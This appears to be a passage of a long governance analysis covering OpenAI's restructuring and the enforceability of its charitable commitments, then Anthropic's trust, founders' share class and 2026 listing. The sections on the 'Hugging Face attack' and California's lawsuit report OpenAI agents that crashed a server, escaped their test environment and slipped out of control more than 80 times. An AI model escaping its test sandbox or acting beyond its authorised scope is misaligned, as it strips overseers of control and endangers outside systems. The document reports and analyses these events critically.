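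It is harder to say whether 26% was a fair price. Under the old structure the charity was due everything above the investors' caps, about $272 billion in total by Matt Levine's estimate. Let V be the total value OpenAI eventually produces for its owners, in billions of dollars. The charity would once have received V − 272 if V was above 272, and otherwise nothing. With 26% of the shares it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when

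V = 272/0.74 ≈ 368.

The new stake is worth more than the old claim only if OpenAI is valued below $368 billion. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the restructuring, the old claim would have been worth $228 billion, compared with $130 billion for the new stake. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the old claim would have been worth $580 billion, compared with about $222 billion for the new stake.

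This calculation is crude because it treats the caps as one fixed sum, leaves out a small equity stake the charity may already have held, and assumes that OpenAI would have become just as valuable with capped investors, who might have put in much less. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers or what the old caps were, so outsiders could not check the exchange. Delaware hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, while Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

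OpenAI defends the restructuring on the grounds that the charity can now do some good sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that the Foundation has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). Under the caps, the Foundation might have waited many years for its first large payment. But the stake and the warrant also give it a financial reason to favour growth. A director who delays a dangerous model may lower the value of the charity's assets. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant's deadline in particular rewards speed.

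The nonprofit also lost its reserved claim over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept such a system off the market. The new terms with Microsoft ended that exclusion.

### The conditions and who can enforce them

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained about 20 commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to object to its restructuring. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the fullest text of these commitments, and the office and OpenAI signed it a day before the restructuring. Delaware's statement of no objection contains most of the same terms. The main commitments are listed below.

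| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests | The Foundation, by removing directors; the attorneys general, if the Foundation fails to; possibly stockholders, who have little reason to |
| Halting a release | The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The Foundation, under its contract with the PBC; the attorneys general, if the committee neglects its duty |
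| Independent directors | Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, and within a year a second Foundation director must stay off the PBC's board | The attorneys general, though the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| Notice | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new PBC mission or a cut in its Class N rights | The attorneys general |
| Resources | The PBC must supply the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation, whose board settles disagreements; the attorneys general |
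| Reporting | The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | The attorneys general |

The first of these is much stronger than the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors. It is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI cannot change its public benefit clause without the Foundation's written approval. But it applies only to "safety and security issues", which exclude lobbying and most commercial decisions. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the phrase. The committee's exact authority also depends partly on an unpublished board resolution of September 2024.

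The memorandum is an agreement between California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the nonprofit. Its terms apply only to those two parties, so a donor, an employee or a member of the public cannot sue under it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine, so Bonta would have to either ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply or use his wider powers over charities.

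The notice clause gives the state time to respond but no power to veto. The memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N shares to the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the PBC's board. An attorney general who objected would have three weeks to prepare a case. That period does not begin until the notice contains all the material facts, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

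The attorneys general also preserved a role for the 2018 Charter. The PBC must publish it, and Delaware's statement commits the company to using the Charter's principles, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the "key concessions". But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is missing from the PBC's certificate and so does not legally bind the company. The state could still use the Charter as evidence of what the mission means, which may be the Charter's main value.

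### The first year

When OpenAI announced the deal, critics predicted that the company would control the charity in practice. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, however, expected a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). There has been little evidence since then. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, reviewed 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it saw no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially breached and one as partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. The coalition has a reason to look for failures, but it could not confirm most of the commitments either way.

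The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits only on the Foundation's board, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said that the company had not resisted. That may be because OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays that mattered little to them. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing when and why the committee asked for the delays.

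The Hugging Face attack in July exposed a gap in this arrangement. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking test, but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The rule about considering only the mission binds directors, but employees made at least some of these decisions, and nothing public shows whether anyone told the committee about them. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was of little use against models that OpenAI was still testing. But the committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer tests if it knew about the problem. OpenAI says that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

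Part-time directors would have trouble finding such problems alone. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists heads of life sciences and finance among the Foundation's first senior hires, along with OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba as head of AI resilience. The Foundation was also looking for an executive director, and six months later it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any employee was assigned to help the committee supervise the PBC. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but his description is hard to reconcile with a structure in which the nonprofit is supposed to check the PBC's safety decisions.

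OpenAI promises to review its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards for each level of risk, at least once a year. By September 2026 it had not updated the framework since April 2025, and had classed GPT-6 Astra as a critical cyber risk before writing the safeguards for that level. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework and slow some training in the meantime. In May it had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking this second framework, but it is weaker than the first because it omits the commitment to stop development when a model reaches a critical level, and mostly covers models released outside the company.

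### Two boards with the same people

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the PBC's board. When these nine decide as Foundation directors whether the PBC is behaving properly, they are judging themselves. The memorandum requires them to attend yearly training on the difference between their two roles, given by the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised the US government, is the second director who serves only the Foundation. OpenAI appointed him on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment plainly meets Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors stay off the PBC's board. California's wording is "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025, but a newcomer serves the same purpose. Christiano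 brings the expertise that Rosie Campbell found missing from the board in 2023. The other nine directors can still outvote him and Kolter on anything that goes to the full board.

Several directors and executives also own parts of companies that deal with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* collects examples, largely from the Musk trial:

- About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo hold equity.
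- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity.
- Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's commercial partners.

Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are major customers of OpenAI. The scorecard calls the pattern "self-dealing". The holdings prove a conflict of interest, but self-dealing would mean that these people used their positions to favour their own companies. Whether they did depends on what they disclosed and whether they stayed out of the decisions. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI can say that most of the board is independent, but the PBC's board judges its own members' independence. Ten state attorneys general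 have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings, and a committee of the House of Representatives is investigating them.

The scorecard opens without naming an author and mentions only that its writers sent Bonta a letter in May 2026. It counts the overlapping directors correctly, but several of its other claims do not match the documents. It says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly. No clause requires this, and the closest one obliges the PBC to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs. The scorecard calls Christiano's appointment last-minute, which is a stretch for seven weeks. It also says that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams after the restructuring, but the first team on its own list, Superalignment, ended in May 2024.

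### The missing word "safely"

The scorecard also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, based on the charity's tax returns. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in Business Standard, noticed that the mission statement in the return for 2024, released in November 2025, no longer included the word "safely", which had appeared in earlier returns. The scholar considers the deletion a significant shift, especially as OpenAI was facing lawsuits over the safety of its products.

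The attorneys general can enforce the charitable purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which is separate from the mission statement on its tax form. OpenAI had last reworded the certificate in 2020, and the memorandum kept that purpose in place for both the Foundation and the PBC. Delaware's summary of the mission, published at the time of the deal, still mentions "safe development and distribution". That October, Taylor said OpenAI remained "dedicated to that same mission". This supports OpenAI on the legal point, but it does not explain why anyone deleted the word from the tax form. The public reads a charity's tax return more often than its certificate, and OpenAI chose to describe itself in the return without mentioning safety.

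By the test for drift, ending the profit caps weakened a specific protection, but the deletion did not. OpenAI replaced the nonprofit's claim on all profits above the caps with a quarter of the shares. If the company becomes as valuable as its investors hope, the public will probably receive much less than it would have under the caps.

### The largest charity in the country

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report of 1 December 2026 quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The $26.8 billion presumably covers the warrant, and is the first public sign of its value.

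The Foundation has spent little of its holdings so far. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit company, and it granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. It has promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, without setting a date, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion within a year. By December it had approved grants of that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, from the Chinese business site TMTPost. A spokesperson told reporters that the holdings would support the mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity.

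One billion dollars is about 0.6% of $167 billion. US law would require a private foundation of this size to spend about 5% a year, or more than $8 billion, but that rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation has a fair excuse for spending less, because it would have to sell shares in an unlisted company to raise that much, and it made its first full-time hires only in March. But grants don't fully measure whether OpenAI keeps its promise. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether the product itself serves humanity matters equally. The Foundation could give away billions wisely and still fail at its purpose if it let the PBC release something catastrophic.

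### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in the summer of 2024, and the case went to trial in a federal court in California in 2026. Since donors cannot enforce a charity's purpose directly, he argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted the money for a particular purpose and could not use it for anything else. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept a benefit they should in fairness give up.

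On 18 May 2026, the advisory jury found that Musk had brought both claims too late. Its finding did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims.

OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on the merits. The court did not decide whether Musk's donations created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether anyone was unjustly enriched at the charity's expense, so OpenAI cannot claim that a court approved of its conduct. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could reach those questions, and he would then still have to prove his claims.

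Time limits on lawsuits work badly when a charity drifts from its mission gradually, because donors may never have a moment when the harm is obvious and they still have time to sue. OpenAI would have told a donor who sued over its new capped-profit company in 2019 that the charity was still in control and that the caps would protect the public. By the time OpenAI proposed to end both the charity's control and the caps, the company was more than five years old. Time limits do have a good purpose, since memories fade and investors who put billions into OpenAI after 2019 needed to know that its structure was lawful. Musk was also in a poor position to say that the change had surprised him, because he had discussed a for-profit company himself in 2017 and OpenAI announced the capped-profit company publicly in 2019.

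### California's lawsuit and the planned listing

Bonta began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) says he served a subpoena later that month, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says he did so in October. He sued the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it tested models in an environment they could escape, knowing the models were dangerous. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

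OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other laboratories have had similar incidents, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control.

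Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, and he could have brought either claim against a company that had never been a charity. These claims may be easier to prove than a breach of the 2025 conditions, because Bonta doesn't have to show what the directors were thinking when they made safety decisions. They also allow remedies that the memorandum lacks. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in total penalties, so the orders and the profits matter far more.

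The complaint also casts doubt on whether the state's rights to information work in practice. Under the memorandum, senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely updates on the company's operations. Yet Bonta says that even a subpoena produced only a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has cooperated constructively.

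Other states have concentrated on harm to ChatGPT's users. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about subjects such as advertising, health data and children (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Florida sued OpenAI that month. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These cases could change how OpenAI designs its products, but they do not depend on its charitable mission.

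OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general* (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and by September press reports pointed to a listing in 2027 or sooner. At a valuation of $852 billion, stockholders need a stake of about $17 billion to sue over the PBC's balancing duty. After a listing, they would need only $2 million. But most of them will have bought the shares to make money, and are more likely to complain about a cautious board than a reckless one. The Foundation's Class N rights should survive a listing, since the PBC cannot weaken them without the Foundation's consent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm this, and that the safety committee's contract will survive as well.

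### Who can enforce a charity's promise

Few donors will be as well placed to sue as Musk, who could pay for years of litigation and had private messages from the founders. He still lost, without a ruling on his main complaint. Someone who had given $1,000 because of the launch post would have had neither the evidence nor the money to sue.

Musk was also a competitor of OpenAI, since he owns the AI company xAI, and so was Meta, which sent the letter. Rivals have the money and the motive to watch a charity closely, but they would gain from crippling it whether or not it had broken a promise. That makes their arguments suspect, but Musk's lawsuit still made useful information public, including Kolter's account of the delayed models and much of the detail about Altman's investments, neither of which OpenAI had volunteered.

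OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could force the board to change its mind. They have not used that power to defend the charity, and many own shares that became more valuable when the restructuring removed the caps on profit. Former employees have done more, by helping to write the letters opposing the first restructuring plan. They could inform the attorneys general but had no legal right to compel them to act.

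Only the attorneys general changed the outcome. They kept the charity in control of the board and secured the rule on safety decisions. Yet California also has a stake in the company's success. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital for AI in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions Bonta won, although this benefits the state more than humanity. His lawsuit a year later suggests that he is still willing to confront the company despite the state's financial interest. But a judge could decide both of his claims without considering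 whether the Foundation's directors put the mission first, and under the 2025 terms hardly anyone except Bonta and Jennings can bring that question to court.

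## Anthropic's trust, its founders' share and its stock market listing

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general can hold it to a charitable purpose, as Bonta and Jennings can hold OpenAI. Its founders instead gave a trust the power to elect directors, one at first and later most of the board. In 2026, shortly before the company sold shares to the public, the founders obtained a majority of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Whether Anthropic keeps to its mission now depends largely on how the trustees, the founders and the employees use their powers over one another.

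### Leaving OpenAI

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been vice president for research there and wrote most of its Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Jack Clark had presented the Charter to Congress. The other founders are Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah and Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister and Anthropic's president. They left around the end of 2020 and set up a company that was supposed to develop AI without cutting corners for profit.

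Anthropic's founders chose a public benefit corporation with a conventional board, rather than a charitable parent like OpenAI's, and added a separate body to select some of the directors. Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who wrote with Askell and Brundage about cooperation between laboratories, spoke with Anthropic while it was designing this arrangement. "They don't want their company to fall apart," she said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

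When OpenAI nearly fell apart in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Hadfield thought a repeat was possible, and her argument was better. Although the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, they were due to elect most of the board, which can. Israel's assurance was most reliable in 2023, when the trustees had elected only one director in five.

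### Shared values and money

Anthropic's founders are the clearest example of people staying together because of shared values. In autumn 2026 all seven were still at the company, and some had known each other for more than a decade, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. OpenAI, by contrast, lost Musk within three years of its launch and Sutskever in 2024.

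Anthropic's reputation for safety also helps it hire. Jan Leike joined in May 2024, the same month he resigned from OpenAI. In its stock market filing, the company lists its "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture among its main advantages, though any company selling shares has an incentive to describe its culture favorably.

Many of Anthropic's early connections came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously. In 2023 TheWrap described the company's leaders as close to the movement and found that at least two trustees had ties to it. A network like this gives a small laboratory recruits who already accept its view of AI, but, as with OpenAI's early hiring, such recruits are less likely to question the whole project.

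Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each kept between 237 and 242 million shares after selling some in the listing. At the offering price of $83, those shares are worth roughly $20 billion, so a founder who honours the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the personal motive for chasing profit, but a founder who wants to do good with the money still has a reason to want a high share price.

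The founders give up little power under the pledge. Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, which hold money set aside for charity, because he has irrevocable proxies over them. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the founders' controlling vote.

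It is harder to tell how much other employees stay because of values rather than money. Before the listing, they could not sell their shares on a public market. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. If few people leave after these restrictions end in May 2027, that will be better evidence of commitment than anyone's decision to stay before then.

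### The Trust as designed in 2023

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why Anthropic created the trust. As a public benefit corporation (PBC), Anthropic could lawfully weigh the public interest against profit when deciding, for example, whether to release a model. But the founders did not think this was enough, because stockholders would still choose the board, and a PBC's directors are not directly accountable to the people whose interests they are supposed to weigh.

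Their answer was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five voting trustees. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects. In the original design, as Morley and colleagues describe it, the special Class T shares would let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising targets. The trustees were also entitled to advance notice of some major board decisions.

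Anthropic chose the first trustees, who were then to choose their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, which gives the company some influence over the people who oversee it. They may ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need, but the company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable effort.

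The designers provided three ways to change the Trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent. The majority required would grow over time, on the reasoning that commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

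The third route protects investors from trustees who behave badly, but it also makes the Trust's strength depend on how hard the supermajority is to assemble.

### Empty seats and a different kind of trustee

The Trust was slow to use its powers. Two of its first five trustees left, in December 2023 and April 2024, and months later it had replaced neither. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that it had also left a vacant board seat unfilled.

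The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in spring 2026, after Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it. Outsiders had trouble working out which directors the Trust had chosen, and some wondered whether Daniela Amodei was one of them. The majority ended on 22 May, when the software executive Jay Kreps stepped down. By one outside count, that left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders.

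Vacancies like this matter because the Trust has a right to a majority of the authorised seats, but an empty seat carries no vote. When the company listed in November, the Trust's share entitled it to elect four of seven directors. If it leaves one of those seats empty, its directors hold only three of the six remaining votes and can't carry a decision on their own.

The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. Those who left include Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who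 advises the US government on security, joined in October.

None of the four trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may be adequate for most of the Trust's work, since people who have run large institutions probably know how to choose directors. But it is a weakness if the trustees have to judge whether the directors they chose were right to accept the company's assurances about a dangerous model. They could ask Anthropic for resources to hire technical advisers, but they would first have to recognise that they needed them.

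In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). They too come from outside AI research.

### Five classes of shares

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of the filing for its stock market listing that day (Anthropic, 2026). The first draft contained no special share for the founders. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares seven drafts, found that Anthropic added one later. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the share was meant to help protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. In September the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change.

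Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
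| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds a single share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total; this includes electing the directors the Trust does not choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which holds a single share | The election and removal of a majority of directors, now four of seven | No |

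The founders' company, Founder LLC, normally decides by majority how to cast the Class F vote, with one vote for each founder. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control it. Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder.

Public investors decide a question only when the founders cannot reach a majority. The Class F share then votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if one founder abstains and the others split three to three over a proposal that 60% of the Class A votes support, Class F also splits 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

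The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote and all seven about 11%. If they vote together, they control roughly 61% of the general vote. Issuing more shares to the public would reduce the 11% but not the 50.1% from Class F, because the voting weight of Class F adjusts automatically.

Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that a majority of the general vote is not necessarily enough to change the Trust's powers, because the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes on only a few matters, presumably exist partly for this purpose. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trustees, so the employees' role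 is now much more explicit.

### When the founders leave

The Class F share has no fixed end date. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The founders' control would therefore last about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell below three. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, based on the October filing, puts the delay at about three years. Either Anthropic shortened the period before the final prospectus or one of the accounts is mistaken.

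Control becomes more concentrated as the number of founders falls. When there are seven members, four must agree, but if only three remain, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. They will not be able to replace the whole board quickly, because it will then be divided into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. The Trust will keep its majority and gain influence, because there will be no founders' vote to balance it. If the Class T share disappeared too, The Standard reports, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit. But only ordinary stockholders would choose the people who interpret those provisions.

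### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing holders sold about 980 million shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record. Six technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at that price, according to The Tech Portal, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

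The Trust's purpose is independent oversight, but its power to elect most of Anthropic's directors also makes it easier for an executive to help choose them. Because of that power, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which may skip some of the usual rules on independence. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors and oversees governance.

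Anthropic also put about 847 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

### How three conflicts might go

If Anthropic had finished a profitable model and the Trust's four directors wanted to hold it back for six months, they could outvote the other three. The founders could not use their 50.1% to overrule the decision, because stockholders do not vote on product releases and the founders cannot remove the Trust's directors. A stockholder with $2 million of shares, about 24,000 at the offering price, could sue, but a court would very probably uphold an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest.

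Anthropic's financial commitments would make it harder to decide to delay a model. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it owed $69.8 billion over the next twelve months under its contracts for computing and other purchases. It could afford one delay. But its total commitments are about $895 billion, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If the board often delayed models, Anthropic might struggle to pay for the computing it has already ordered, even if no shareholder complained.

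The Trust's directors would also be asking Anthropic to slow down alone, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the company does not intend to do so. The directors could vote for a delay only if they knew of a problem, and the executives run the tests. The trustees cannot order a delay themselves, so if their directors wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees would have to replace those directors.

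After losing such a vote, the founders might try to reduce the Trust's powers. If the trustees agreed, the founders' general votes would probably be enough for stockholder approval. If the trustees refused, the founders would need the employees' votes. Anthropic's staff would then vote formally on the kind of question that OpenAI's staff settled in 2023 by threatening to leave.

The employees' votes are hard to predict. Many joined because of the company's promises about safety, and the trustees could appeal to them directly. But they also own shares that a delay might make less valuable, and they know the founders far better than they know the trustees. At OpenAI, nearly all employees sided with the chief executive against directors who would not explain themselves. The trustees would probably lose if they waited until a crisis to make themselves known to the staff.

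The Trust might have a countermove. If founders lose their place in Founder LLC when they leave Anthropic, a board with a Trust majority could dismiss five of them as employees and start the countdown to the end of Class F. The founders would still have well over a year to use their votes, and a company that had just dismissed most of its founders might not survive that long in its present form. So the trustees would gain more from threatening the dismissals than from carrying them out.

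Public shareholders could do very little to replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Together, all holders other than the founders would have only about 39% of the general vote. If the founders deadlocked and the public won all three seats open to stockholders, the Trust's four directors would still be a majority of the board. The shareholders' best chance would be to persuade those four, who could dismiss Amodei without the founders' approval. Shareholders could also sell their shares, but a falling price would not remove anyone. It would hurt staff who are paid in stock and make new capital more expensive.

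### Is the Trust powerless?

An early forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could overrule the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the agreement that would show how easily. The post accepted that someone may need to step in if the trustees abuse their power, but objected that Anthropic praised its own governance while withholding the legal text it depended on.

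After examining Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the critic softened the criticism and tentatively found the amendment threshold reasonable. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also reports a claim, which the critic had not verified, that the stockholders' right to enforce the Trust is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. Even if true, this does not answer the objection in *Amoral Drift* that stockholders are the wrong people to enforce the Trust. An outsider had to reconstruct the rules from a state filing, which supports the complaint about secrecy. Anthropic explained its governance most fully in 2026, when it had to do so to sell shares.

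Critics of the 2026 structure worry more about the founders. The Los Angeles Times column calls their control "designed to be impregnable" and says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had stopped caring about safety. The column is right about ordinary stockholders, but it gives too little weight to the Trust's four directors, who have the legal power to dismiss any executive. It is less clear whether they would ever use this power, because they work part-time, depend on the founders for information, and were elected by trustees whose power the founders and staff may be able to take away. As far as the public knows, the Trust's directors have not yet overruled the founders on anything important.

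Anthropic's defenders can point to real protection from investors. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, but as business partners they hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. Amazon's stake is also capped at 12%. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Seven people share the founders' vote, whereas Musk holds most of the power at SpaceX. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that the structure makes a hostile takeover harder, which is useful if the likely buyer cares less about safety than the founders do.

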